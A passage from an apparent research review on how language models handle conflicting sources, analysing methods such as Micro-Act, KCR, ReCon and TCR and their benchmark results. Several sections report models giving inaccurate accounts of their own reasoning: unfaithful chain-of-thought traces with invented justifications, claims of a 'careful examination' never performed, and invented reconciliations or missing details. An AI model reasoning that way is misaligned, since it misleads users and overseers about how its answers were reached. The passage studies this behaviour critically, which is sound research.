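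This weakness matters a lot for over-rationalization. Liu and colleagues count a document as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. Applying their rules to the two pages about Joan Petrie's employer could give the following scores.

| Sentence in the answer | Claims extracted | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrie works for Ashby Water. | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| The college employs Petrie and has lent her to Ashby Water. | 1 | 0 | 0 |
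| The staff list gives the college, and the news item gives Ashby Water. | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

The invented loan gets a perfect score because each page supports half of it. The accurate report of the disagreement scores as badly as the answer that ignores one page, because the system splits the report into two claims and each page contradicts one of them. These scores would change if the system split the sentence about the loan or kept the accurate report whole. Even so, a low score can't show that a model acknowledged a contradiction, since the model may have explained it away.

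### Equal weight for unequal evidence

The scores can't show whether the balanced prompts made models overweight weak evidence either. Liu and colleagues treat all documents as equally reliable, which they acknowledge is a limitation. If nine good sources support a claim and a hoax page contradicts it, stating the claim plainly gives a CS-R of 0.1. A hedged sentence that every page partly supports gives zero, so a model would score better by hedging to accommodate the hoax. The reports covered contentious topics, where hedging is often right, so the experiment didn't test the same prompts on questions where one side is simply wrong.

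In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a system that gives the model two documents in favour of a position, two against it and one neutral, along with a prompt meant to reduce bias. The system made answers less one-sided after the researchers had flooded the document collection with accurate material from one side. But they designed it for controversial questions with no accepted answer. On a settled question, it would give the model as many documents supporting a fringe view as opposing it.

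Models don't always drift towards false balance under pressure. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models scored near the minimum for false balance when users expressed scepticism about science. A Llama model even used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus. But the pressure came from users, so the result doesn't show how these models would weigh conflicting documents.

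Liu and colleagues' other experiment is more informative about unequal evidence, because its questions have right answers. They used TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and gave four models ten web pages per question. When the system found a conflicted claim in a model's answer, it showed the model the conflicting evidence and prompted it to reconsider which sources were most reliable. Accuracy rose for all four models, by 1.0 to 4.1 points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite improved the most. On the questions with a detected conflict, it corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones.

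Some of the improvement may have come from the second attempt itself, since the researchers didn't test whether models improve when they reconsider without being shown the conflict. For every model, reconsidering after seeing the conflict did work better than a single attempt with a prompt that warned about contradictions. Both prompts asked the model to choose the most reliable answer rather than give a balanced one.

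A model can also choose the wrong answer. When asked whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore, one model correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. It changed its answer after reconsidering, because several pages it treated as authoritative stated that chewing gum itself was illegal.

A fairer test of balance would include some conflicts that a model should reconcile and others that it should settle. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (2026) makes this distinction for medical research. When two studies reach different results because they used different cells or patients, a model should explain how both can be right. If the studies really do disagree, the model has to weigh the strength of their methods, for example by trusting a randomised trial over a preliminary laboratory test. The benchmark counts "passive hedging" as a failure here.

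## Methods that make a model decide between conflicting sources

Prompts that asked for balance barely reduced the share of conflicted claims in models' reports, so researchers have also tried more forceful methods. Some have the model make a series of small comparisons, and others train it on conflicting documents. Recent models still need such methods. *KC-Bench* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that act through software tools, and none could reliably correct false facts, check identities and resolve conflicts over time. A missed conflict could affect the model's actions.

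Huo and colleagues noticed over-rationalization while testing one such method, Micro-Act, and counted how often it occurred. The other methods below were evaluated on accuracy, refusals or conflict detection. Those scores can improve even if a model invents reconciliations just as often.

### Micro-Act, step by step

Micro-Act is a long prompt, so it needs no training. Huo and colleagues tell the model to act as a detective who receives evidence from suspects and has eight turns to find every point where that evidence conflicts with the model's own knowledge. In each turn, the model writes a short thought and takes one of five actions. They also warn the model that it will lose its job if it fails to choose an action.

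| Action | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Generate knowledge | Writes what it remembers about the question. |
| Reason | Writes a step-by-step path from one source to an answer. |
| Assert | Judges whether two statements conflict. |
| Decompose | Splits a complex step into smaller ones. |
| Terminate | Ends the session once it is confident of an answer. |

If *Hₜ* is the record after turn *t*, the algorithm adds the model's thought *Tₜ*, its action *Aₜ* and the result *Oₜ*:

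$$H_t = H_{t-1} \cup \{T_t, A_t, O_t\}$$

At each step, the model has access to all the earlier steps. If it finds a conflict in material that is still complex, the algorithm forces it to break that material down further.

The prompt supplies the first three turns, so they are the same for every question. Suppose the question is who employs Joan Petrie, the retrieved document is the news item about Ashby Water, and the model's memorized answer is Dunmore College. A session could go like this:

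| Turn | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reason from the news item | It calls Petrie an engineer at Ashby Water, so Ashby Water employs her. |
| 2 | Generate knowledge | Petrie is an engineer on the staff of Dunmore College. |
| 3 | Reason from that knowledge | She is on the college's staff, so the college employs her. |
| 4 | Decompose the comparison | Compare her profession, then her employer. |
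| 5 | Assert: profession | No conflict. |
| 6 | Assert: employer | Conflict. |
| 7 | Terminate | The model chooses an answer. |

A model that compared the two accounts as wholes might treat them as compatible because both describe an engineer. Splitting the comparison isolates the point on which they differ, but none of the five actions establishes which source is right. By turn 7 the model has located the conflict, but it still has to choose between an undated news item and a memory of unknown age, and it could invent the secondment as easily as before.

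The model itself judges whether a comparison is too complex and needs splitting. Models split comparisons about 15% of the time when the context was under 100 tokens long and 95% of the time when it was over 400. An eight-turn limit ensures that the process ends. Huo and colleagues argue that the splitting must end because each split lowers the complexity and the model stops once it reaches a level it can handle. That doesn't quite follow, since a quantity can keep shrinking without ever reaching a given level, as 1 + 1/*t* never reaches 1.

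### What Micro-Act gained

Micro-Act scored higher than every older prompt on all four models. GKP, which puts the model's own statement beside the document, was the best of the older prompts.

| Model | ConflictBank, GKP | ConflictBank, Micro-Act | KRE, GKP | KRE, Micro-Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.40% | 22.30% | 55.30% | 59.50% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.53% | 26.93% | 44.45% | 51.10% |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 15.83% | 26.50% | 43.55% | 54.90% |
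| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 6.83% | 18.30% | 32.75% | 46.60% |

Despite these gains, models using Micro-Act still got roughly three quarters or more of the ConflictBank questions wrong, and only two beat the 25% accuracy expected from random guessing.

Although the method is meant to make the model decide, 63% of the errors that Huo and colleagues analysed were refusals to choose, such as "I don't know". GPT-4o-mini was right on 36.6% of questions across all five datasets. If its errors divided in the same way, it declined to answer about 40% of the questions and answered about 23% wrongly. The accuracy figures would then understate how well the method serves a user who prefers no answer to a wrong one.

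The tests also favour any method that makes a model distrust documents. In both ConflictBank and KRE, the answer in the conflicting document always counts as wrong. The prompt introduces the document as evidence from suspects, and a model that responded by always relying on its memory would score well. On questions without a conflict, the document and the memory support the same answer, so distrusting the document does little harm there too. GPT-4o-mini scored less than two points lower on those questions with Micro-Act than with the simplest prompt. Neither test includes conflicts in which the document is right and the memory is out of date, like the updated facts in WikiRecentChanges. Until someone tests Micro-Act on such facts, its gains could come from better judgement or from a general preference for memory.

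Huo and colleagues removed the method's parts one at a time to find out which ones matter. The "navigational" actions are generating knowledge and reasoning, and the "functional" action is asserting.

| Version | Misinformation | Temporal | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Micro-Act | 26.1% | 27.9% | 24.9% |
| Without navigational actions | 18.4% | 18.5% | 15.7% |
| Without functional actions | 13.8% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
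| Without decomposition | 4.2% | 4.5% | 0.8% |

Decomposition looks like the essential part, but the size of the drop is surprising. A model without decomposition can still write out both accounts and compare them, much as in GKP, which scored over 15% on three of the four models. Removing decomposition may have disrupted the whole procedure, because the prompt's scripted fourth turn is about what to decompose. The ablation measured only accuracy, so a score of 0.8% could mean that the model followed the document, answered "uncertain", or over-rationalized.

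Huo and colleagues counted traces and found less over-rationalization with Micro-Act than with GKP. Decomposition may be the reason, but the prompt format could also have contributed. The prompt tells the model to keep its thoughts brief and makes locating conflicts its objective, so the model has less room and less reason to write that two accounts are compatible. This would suppress correct reconciliations as well as invented ones, for example when two passages are both true because they describe different people called Anne Hathaway.

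Models also decomposed more often on temporal and semantic conflicts, which are the easiest to reconcile. GPT-4o averaged 1.6 decompositions on temporal conflicts and 1.5 on semantic ones, compared with 0.8 on misinformation. Huo and colleagues take this as a sign that the conflict lies deeper in the text, but the model could equally have kept looking for a contradiction between statements that don't contradict each other.

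With GPT-4o, Micro-Act costs $0.020 and takes 1.9 seconds per query, compared with $0.012 and 1.3 seconds for GKP. On ConflictBank it answered 6.9 more questions per hundred correctly, so each additional correct answer cost about 12 cents, which is cheap for a medical question but expensive for a search engine.

### Rewarding a model for choosing one side

Unlike Micro-Act, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged, KCR trains the model through reinforcement learning. According to *ReCon* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026), KCR pairs two conflicting documents and extracts a structured line of reasoning from each. It then rewards the model for logical consistency, to encourage it to select one coherent side rather than blend the two. Blending contradictory accounts is close to over-rationalization, so KCR targets the behaviour more directly than most methods do.

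Ma and colleagues compared KCR with reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers. In that simpler method, the model writes five answers to each question, and each answer earns a reward *r* of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then makes an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If two of the five answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.2 and each wrong one about −0.8. A trace that reached the right employer through an invented secondment gets the same 1.2 as one that weighed the evidence properly. A reward that also covers the reasoning could in principle separate them.

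The next table shows how much KCR changed F1, in points, compared with the correctness-only reward. F1 here measures the overlap between the model's answer and the right one. The researchers trained every model on part of ConflictBank and used RAMDocs, a second benchmark of conflicting documents, only for testing.

| Model | ConflictBank, between documents | ConflictBank, document against memory | RAMDocs, between documents | RAMDocs, document against memory |
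|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | +4.37 | −1.41 | +1.81 | −3.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +3.77 | +0.45 | +2.16 | −3.10 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +3.68 | −0.74 | +3.48 | −3.25 |

KCR helped when documents conflicted with each other, which is the problem it was designed for. It made little difference or did harm when a document contradicted the model's memory, the kind of conflict in which Huo and colleagues observed over-rationalization.

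Even the gains on conflicts between documents may not depend on rewarding consistency. ReCon, Ma and colleagues' own method, rewards only correct answers. It tracks which type of conflict is producing the weaker training signal and gives the model extra attempts at that type, restarting from a point in a failed trace where the model's uncertainty jumped. With Qwen2.5-7B, ReCon scored 82.03 on ConflictBank's conflicts between documents, against 82.20 for KCR, and it beat KCR on the other two models. On conflicts with the model's memory, it scored 82.97 against KCR's 74.60.

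The order of training also matters. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.76 on conflicts between documents when the researchers trained it on those first and then on conflicts with memory, compared with 78.43 when they mixed the two. A model can therefore lose some of its skill at one kind of conflict while it learns another.

None of these scores is comparable to Micro-Act's 27%, because Ma and colleagues trained their models on the same benchmark they tested them on, and a trained model can learn which kinds of answers are scored as correct on a particular benchmark. Qwen2.5-7B's scores with KCR were 20 to 30 points lower on RAMDocs.

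### Can a consistent story be false?

A reward for consistency helps a model find the truth only if false accounts are less consistent than true ones. Let *t* be the chance that a true document passes a consistency check and *f* the chance that a false one does. Passing the check changes the odds that a document is true by the ratio of the two:

$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{false} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{true})}{P(\text{false})} \times \frac{t}{f}$$

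If a check passes 95% of true documents and 60% of false ones, passing it raises the probability that a document is true from 50% to 61%. If the check instead passes 90% of false documents, the probability rises only to 51%.

ConflictBank's false passages are close to the second case, because Su and colleagues kept only those that supported the intended false claim. The passage about Anne Hathaway's Hugo Award, for example, is internally consistent. A language model asked for a convincing article seldom contradicts itself the way a careless forger might.

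Over-rationalization makes the same problem harder because it produces a consistent story. The account in which Dunmore College has lent Petrie to Ashby Water, for example, contains no contradiction. KCR should discourage such accounts by rewarding the choice of one side, but a model trained to choose a side might also reject a secondment that one of the documents actually mentions. The F1 scores can't show whether either happens. Finding out would require reading the traces from before and after training and checking each reconciliation against the documents.

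### Training a model to write out its judgement

Mishra and colleagues supervised the reasoning directly by training four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write a trace with a fixed structure. The model first labels each document as supporting an answer, partially supporting one, or irrelevant, and notes its key fact and the quality of its source. It then assigns the set of documents to one of Cattan and colleagues' five categories of disagreement. Finally, it writes an answer with citations or refuses because the evidence is insufficient.

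The training and validation data contain 943 examples, 294 of which call for a refusal. A committee of language models labelled the documents by weighted vote. In a check of 100 labels, the committee agreed with the majority vote of three human reviewers on 92% of them.

The clearest gain was in deciding when to refuse. Mishra and colleagues measure this with Refusal F1,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

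where *P* is the share of the model's refusals that were warranted and *R* is the share of warranted refusals that it made. No untrained model scored above 0.429 with any of the three prompts, and no trained one scored below 0.826. With the longest prompt, Llama-3.1-8B refused 23.4% of the questions it should have refused before training and 98.4% afterwards. Its unwarranted refusals on questions with web documents fell from 13.4% to 2.8%, so it hadn't simply become more cautious.

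However, most of those refusals have little to do with contradiction. Of the benchmark's 128 refusal examples, 102 are labelled as having no conflict or only complementary information. The training taught models to recognise missing evidence, which is a different skill from abstaining because sources contradict each other, as Sadowski and Chudziak's contradiction gate makes a model do.

Training didn't reliably improve the choice of answer. On questions with a single correct conclusion, training made models adopt that conclusion more often in 7 of 12 combinations of model and prompt, about what chance would produce. With the shortest prompt, Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 75.7% to 68.6%.

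Another large gain is partly due to citation format. Mishra and colleagues count a claim as grounded only if a suitable document supports it and the model cites that document. With a 40-word prompt, untrained models scored at most 0.108 and trained ones at least 0.792. That prompt doesn't describe the citation format, so an untrained model could write a well-supported answer and still score close to zero.

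The written trace seems to help beyond the examples themselves. When the researchers trained two of the models on the same examples without the trace, those models did worse on every measure with the shortest prompt. However, the versions trained with traces had also seen 3% to 6% more examples.

Telling trained models the correct category of disagreement raised their score for responding appropriately by only 0.013 on average. This helped far more in Cattan and colleagues' experiment, where the models had no such training. Perhaps the trained models already identify the category well enough, and their remaining failures have other causes. But the LLM judges agreed only moderately with people on this score (a kappa of 0.41), so a small effect is hard to detect.

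Mishra and colleagues' trace would make one part of over-rationalization easy to count, though they didn't measure over-rationalization themselves. A model makes this mistake when it labels a set of documents "complementary information" even though one of them is false. The count would be rough because the benchmark has only 37 misinformation examples. If a model made the mistake on 20% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 points either way. The training data have just 20 such examples, so the models have also had little training in telling a false document from a complementary one.

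### Giving the model a conflict signal

A model may detect a conflict internally without acting on it. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* reports signs of this in the models it tested. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to use this kind of signal with a method called Transparent Conflict Resolution (TCR), which measures the signal separately and feeds it back to the model.

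TCR uses two encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o expand facts from Wikidata into paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated statements. They trained one encoder to place a fact near both its paraphrases and its contradictions, which share its topic, and the other to place it near its paraphrases only. If two texts are close together in the first encoder but far apart in the second, they probably discuss the same thing and disagree.

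A third number estimates whether the model can answer the question from memory. TCR converts the three numbers into a short learned prefix for the prompt and leaves the main model unchanged. It increases the parameter count by 0.3% and runs at 94% of the original speed.

On the researchers' own set of Wikidata conflicts, TCR detected conflicts with an F1 of 84.3, compared with 79.1 for the next best method and 71.2 for ordinary prompting. Llama-3-8B with TCR answered 54.8% of real questions correctly when its only document was the top Google result, 3.6 points more than with the next best method. With the larger Llama-3-13B, the advantage was only 0.2 points.

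TCR's most important result for conflicts is unclear. Ye and colleagues write that TCR cut the rate at which misleading documents override a model's answer by 29.3 points. But in their results, the score they label "lower is better" rises from 19.5 with ordinary prompting to 61.9 with TCR for Llama-3-8B on one test. They probably reversed the label, because they mark the high values as the best ones and, when they remove parts of the method, treat a drop in the score as damage. Even so, none of the differences from ordinary prompting is 29.3 points, so the claim needs correcting before anyone relies on it.

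The method also depends heavily on the model's confidence. When the estimated chance that the model could answer from memory was below 0.3, the model switched to the document's answer about 42% of the time, compared with 4% when the chance was above 0.7. Ye and colleagues suggest trusting memory above 0.7. That is sensible for Juan Soto's birthplace but could be a mistake for his team, because a model can have high confidence in the club that a player has just left.

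TCR is transparent in that a person can inspect its three numbers, and a combined conflict score correlates fairly well with human judgements (0.69). But a person can't tell from the numbers how a model reconciled two sources, and Ye and colleagues didn't examine reasoning traces, so their experiments can't show whether TCR affects over-rationalization.

Their mathematical analysis does help to explain why finding a conflict isn't enough. Let *α* be the share of misleading documents that a detector misses, *ζ* the error rate when it misses one, and *β* the error rate when it finds one and warns the model. The overall error rate on misleading documents is then

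$$(1-\alpha)\beta + \alpha\zeta$$

Suppose the detector misses 15% of conflicts, the model always answers wrongly when a conflict is missed, and a warned model still answers wrongly half the time. The error rate is then 57.5%. A perfect detector would lower it only to 50%, while halving the warned model's errors would lower it to about 36%. Ye and colleagues stress missing few conflicts, which is right when a warned model nearly always answers correctly, but Micro-Act's scores on ConflictBank suggest that models are far from that accurate.

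## Whether more capable models over-rationalize more

Huo and colleagues report that GPT-4o over-rationalized more often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini, and that this lowered GPT-4o's accuracy with GKP. This is unexpected because a method that asks a model to compare sources should work better as models improve. If the finding holds generally, over-rationalization will get worse as models become more capable.

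A model can be "more capable" because it is larger, belongs to a newer generation, or has extra training in reasoning at length. The evidence on over-rationalization doesn't point the same way for all three.

### GPT-4o against GPT-4o-mini

With GKP on ConflictBank, GPT-4o scored 15.40%, which is 2.1 percentage points below GPT-4o-mini. If the 3,000 questions are independent, the standard error of that gap is

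$$\sqrt{\frac{0.154 \times 0.846 + 0.1753 \times 0.8247}{3000}} \approx 0.0096$$

or about one point. Two equally accurate models would differ by this much about one time in 40. That would be reasonable evidence if it were the only comparison, but Huo and colleagues ran both models with seven prompts on two benchmarks. The table gives GPT-4o's lead over GPT-4o-mini in each case, in percentage points.

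| Prompt | ConflictBank | KRE |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end | +2.6 | +12.7 |
| Few-shot | +3.5 | +12.4 |
| Chain of thought | +3.4 | +7.9 |
| Self-ask | +0.6 | +16.6 |
| Comparative | +9.6 | +10.1 |
| GKP | −2.1 | +10.9 |
| Micro-Act | −4.6 | +8.4 |

GPT-4o led in 12 of the 14 comparisons. Its lead on KRE doesn't contradict the claim, because KRE contains only misinformation, where over-rationalization was rarer. The Micro-Act row is harder to explain, because Huo and colleagues counted fewer over-rationalizing traces with Micro-Act than with GKP. If over-rationalization were lowering GPT-4o's scores, its deficit should have shrunk, but it more than doubled. The comparative prompt also fits the claim poorly. Much like GKP, it has the model put an answer from the document next to one from memory, yet GPT-4o led by almost ten points.

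The other pair of models doesn't show the reversal. With GKP, LLaMA-3.1-70B beat LLaMA-3.1-8B on ConflictBank by nine points.

Huo and colleagues also explain the Micro-Act results in two ways that are in tension. They attribute the extra decomposition on temporal and semantic conflicts to these being easier to over-rationalize. But GPT-4o-mini split its comparisons more often than GPT-4o on every type of conflict, for example 2.3 times per question against 1.5 on semantic ones. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o-mini should over-rationalize more, yet the researchers attribute this difference to the smaller model's lower tolerance for complexity.

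A count of traces could settle whether more capable models over-rationalize more, but the researchers' count doesn't appear to have included GPT-4o. It may have compared two sizes of LLaMA, though they draw no conclusion about size from it. The published support for the claim about GPT-4o is therefore the researchers' observation and a small difference in accuracy.

That difference has other possible causes. A stronger model may more often recognize that a semantic question is ambiguous and lose the point by answering "uncertain". It may also follow documents more readily. According to a summary in *MillStone* (2025), *ConflictBank*'s own experiments found that larger models were more susceptible to knowledge conflicts than smaller ones in the same family. That finding concerns which source a model follows, not over-rationalization.

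### The same two models, in reverse order

Arcuschin and colleagues tested versions of both GPT models for a related fault and found a large difference in the opposite direction. They used 4,834 pairs of questions about little-known places, books, films and people. Each pair posed the same comparison in both orders, and they asked a model each question ten times.

A pair counted as unfaithful if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its answers to the version it did worse on followed a general lean towards yes or no on that kind of question. For example, when asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always said no, reasoning correctly from the hemispheres. With the places swapped, it usually said no again, this time wrongly, and in one response it argued that "south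 of" means little for places on different continents.

| Smaller or earlier model | Unfaithful pairs | Larger or later model | Unfaithful pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% | GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% | DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.84% |

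GPT-4o-mini's rate was about 36 times GPT-4o's. GPT-4o-mini also changed its line of argument between the two versions in 78.3% of its unfaithful pairs, compared with 23.1% for GPT-4o, which is only about four pairs.

This isn't a test of over-rationalization, because the model is never shown the two conflicting answers together and so has nothing to reconcile. In both behaviours, though, the model gives a plausible argument for a conclusion that the facts don't support. Part of GPT-4o's advantage may also come from knowledge, since a model that can recall the length of an obscure film is less likely to make one up. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the differences between models, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about as accurate as its predecessor and had four times the rate of unfaithful pairs.

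### When a text contradicts a database

Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested a closer match to the original setting in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*. They gave 12 models a written passage that conflicted with entries from a knowledge graph, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. Either source could be the false one, and the prompt warned that the evidence might be inconsistent.

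Larger models were generally more accurate when one source was wrong. On the 802 questions that either source could answer alone, LLaMA-3.1-70B gave exactly the right answer 32.7% of the time when the graph was wrong, compared with 19.2% for the 8B version. When the passage was wrong, the figures were 49.0% and 41.2%. The improvement from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.1 was smaller. GPT-5.1 was about five points better when the passage was wrong, but when the graph was wrong it was right 32.1% of the time, compared with 32.7% for GPT-4o.

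In one of the researchers' examples, the question is in which city the speaker of a quotation died. The evidence attributes the quotation to Richard Nixon. The graph gives New York City as his place of death, and a false passage gives Los Angeles. GPT-4o answered with both cities. A person can't die in two cities, so the answer treats contradictory evidence as equally valid, although the model gave no justification.

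The scores offer a rough way to see how common such answers were. Zhao and colleagues report exact match, which requires the whole answer to be right, and F1, which gives partial credit. If a question has one right answer and the model lists it beside a wrong one, precision is ½ and recall is 1, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \tfrac12 \times 1}{\tfrac12 + 1} = \frac23$$

while exact match is zero. When conflicting evidence leads a model to list both answers, the difference between its two scores should therefore widen. The next table gives that difference in points, before and after a false graph replaces the true one.

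| Model | No conflict | False graph | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16.6 | 17.6 | 1.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 4.9 | 14.2 | 9.2 |
| GPT-4o | 3.0 | 21.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.9 | 14.7 | 11.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.0 | 13.3 | 9.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 4.9 | 21.4 | 16.5 |

If all of the widening came from pairing one right answer with one wrong one, GPT-4o would have done this on about 28% of the questions and GPT-5.1 on 18%. The larger LLaMA model and the DeepSeek model that reasons at length both widened more than their counterparts, which partly supports Huo and colleagues' claim. The fall from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 is evidence against it.

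These figures are only suggestive. Some questions have several right answers, so an answer that leaves one out can be scored as partly right. LLaMA-3.1-8B already gave many partly right answers when nothing conflicted, which could hide an increase. A model that lists both cities may also be hedging, without explaining in its trace how both could be true.

### What training in reasoning does

Huo and colleagues also tested models trained specifically for reasoning. They ran Micro-Act with OpenAI's o3-mini and with Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode, on 300 questions for each type of conflict. Both models beat GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.1-70B on all three types, by more on misinformation than on temporal or semantic conflicts. The researchers conclude that stronger reasoning raises accuracy but also makes a model more prone to over-rationalize.

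They infer that second part from accuracy and don't report a count of these models' traces. With 300 questions per type, chance alone could make a lead look narrower. If all the scores were near 30% and the samples independent, the difference between two leads would have a 95% margin of

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{4 \times 0.3 \times 0.7}{300}} \approx 0.10$$

or about ten points. The lead could also narrow because better reasoning can expose a false claim but can't tell a model which of two women called Anne Hathaway a question is about.

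Research on abstention provides stronger evidence that reasoning training has a drawback. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 unanswerable questions from 20 datasets. Some questions lacked a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight when its owner asks about a dose of medicine. Others had a false premise or no known answer.

On average, the larger versions of LLaMA 3.1 (70B and 405B) abstained on about the same share of unanswerable questions as the 8B version. But two reasoning models that Kirichenko and colleagues tested abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Two pairs are weak evidence for a general rule, but abstention also fell in Tülu 3, a series of openly available checkpoints, after the training stage that rewards verifiably correct answers.

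These models failed in a way that is close to over-rationalization. They often invented the missing detail and then solved the problem as if the user had supplied it. Their reasoning traces contained more expressions of uncertainty than their answers, which were still definite. When the researchers let *s1*, one of the two reasoning models, reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models detect internally that a problem has no solution but don't abstain.

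However, none of the benchmark's six categories covers contradictions between documents. A model that tends to invent details to fill a gap, such as a dog's weight, may also tend to invent details that remove a conflict, such as Joan Petrie's secondment, but Kirichenko and colleagues didn't test that.

Arcuschin and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet abstained less often and invented more reasons for its answers when it had a larger thinking budget. It had two unfaithful pairs with a budget of 1,024 tokens and about 12 with a budget of 64,000. The share of questions on which it gave no clear answer at least once in ten attempts fell from 27.1% with the smaller budget to 6.5% with the larger one. The researchers read some of the cases and found that the longer traces ended in made-up reasons for a yes or a no. Both rates of unfaithfulness are tiny, and both are lower than the 1.84% for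 the same model without thinking. Some reasoning seems to have made this model much more faithful, and a lot more reasoning slightly less so.

### Noticing more conflicts

If more capable models do over-rationalize more, one reason could be that they notice more contradictions and so have more to explain away. Let *d* be the share of conflicts that a model notices and *s* the share of those that it explains away without support. Its rate of over-rationalization is then

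$$R = d \times s$$

In Wallat and colleagues' work on changing facts, GPT-OSS-120B detected 42.3% of conflicts about stable facts, compared with 16.8% for Qwen-3-8B. With those values of *d*, the larger model would over-rationalize more often overall unless its *s* were less than 40% of the smaller model's. It could therefore be better at judging the conflicts it detects and still produce more bad reconciliations in total.

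If this explanation is right, a higher count wouldn't mean that the model reasons worse. It also wouldn't necessarily lower accuracy, because a model that misses a conflict usually follows the document and gets the answer wrong. If it starts noticing the conflict but explains it away, its answer is still wrong.

There is some evidence that small models also register conflicts. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* used a linear classifier to distinguish conflicting from consistent evidence in the internal activity of LLaMA-3.1-8B. The same trends, including the order in which the types of conflict became distinguishable, appeared in GPT-OSS-20B, a larger model from another developer. If small models already have this information, capability may affect what a model writes about a conflict more than whether it registers the conflict. However, the classifier's success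 shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

Noticing a conflict can also protect a model from false evidence. In Luo and colleagues' tests with false medical and economic documents, responses that flagged the conflict were more likely to keep the right answer. Noticing more conflicts would then raise *d* but lower *s*, so their product could rise or fall.

### Writing better explanations

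More capable models may also accept a reconciliation because they are good at writing one. When Chan and colleagues told models to reconcile two statements, larger models usually succeeded more often. A weak model that tries to explain how Petrie can work for both employers may write such a poor explanation that it abandons the attempt and picks one employer. A strong model may come up with the secondment immediately and have no reason to look further.

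Arcuschin and colleagues' study includes an example of persuasive bad reasoning on a competition mathematics problem, which asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in its non-thinking mode, tried one set of numbers for *n* = 2, which failed, then wrote that after "careful examination of the constraints" there were no solutions for any *n* of 2 or more. The conclusion is right, but the trace contains no such examination. Claude's flaws on the study's competition problems were subtler than the many plain errors the weaker Qwen 72B made.

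Labellers are more likely to miss subtle flaws, so a count of over-rationalization could understate the rate in strong models. But in all three pairs of models the researchers compared on these problems, the version that reasons at length took fewer illogical shortcuts in its correct answers.

Zhao and colleagues' method gives some evidence that models good at explaining don't necessarily reconcile contradictory evidence. The method has the model list every candidate answer with a short explanation, then choose one. If a good explanation for each side were enough to mislead a model, this should have hurt the stronger models most. With a wrong graph, GPT-4o's exact-match score rose from 32.7% to 43.1%, and with a wrong passage it fell from 46.6% to 41.9%. The much weaker Qwen3-8B gained six points with a wrong graph and lost 31 with a wrong passage. GPT-4o had the best overall results of the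 six models reported in detail. However, the method forces a choice at the end, which an ordinary prompt may not.

### Producing reasons and checking them

Models might also be better at producing reasons than at checking them. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by taking correct solutions to math problems and damaging the reasoning while leaving the final answer right. Some of the 1,001 damaged solutions lack a premise or a step, some have their steps in a random order, and some use circular reasoning. A model that only checks the final answer against its own will miss the damage.

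Nine models graded the solutions on a scale from 0 to 3, and any grade below 3 counted as noticing a flaw. All nine solved at least 94.7% of the original problems but did much worse as graders. OpenAI's o1 noticed 25.2% of the flaws, GPT-5 51.6%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78.9% and Claude Fable 5, the best, 83.4%. When the final answer was also wrong, every model noticed at least 97.4%.

The researchers also had 195 people do both tasks. People solved 80.8% of the problems and noticed 74.5% of the flaws, a much smaller drop than the models'. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they saw only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. Even so, the two best models noticed a larger share of flaws than people did.

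Sun and colleagues use the term "forced rationalization" for cases where the grader notices something odd and invents a justification for it. In one problem, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The damaged solution correctly has 40 miles remaining after the first stop and 25 miles between the stops, but it leaves out the step that subtracts 15. DeepSeek-R1 noticed the gap, wrote that the student must have done the subtraction "internally", and treated the omission as minor. Like the invented secondment, this is an added assumption that makes two things fit.

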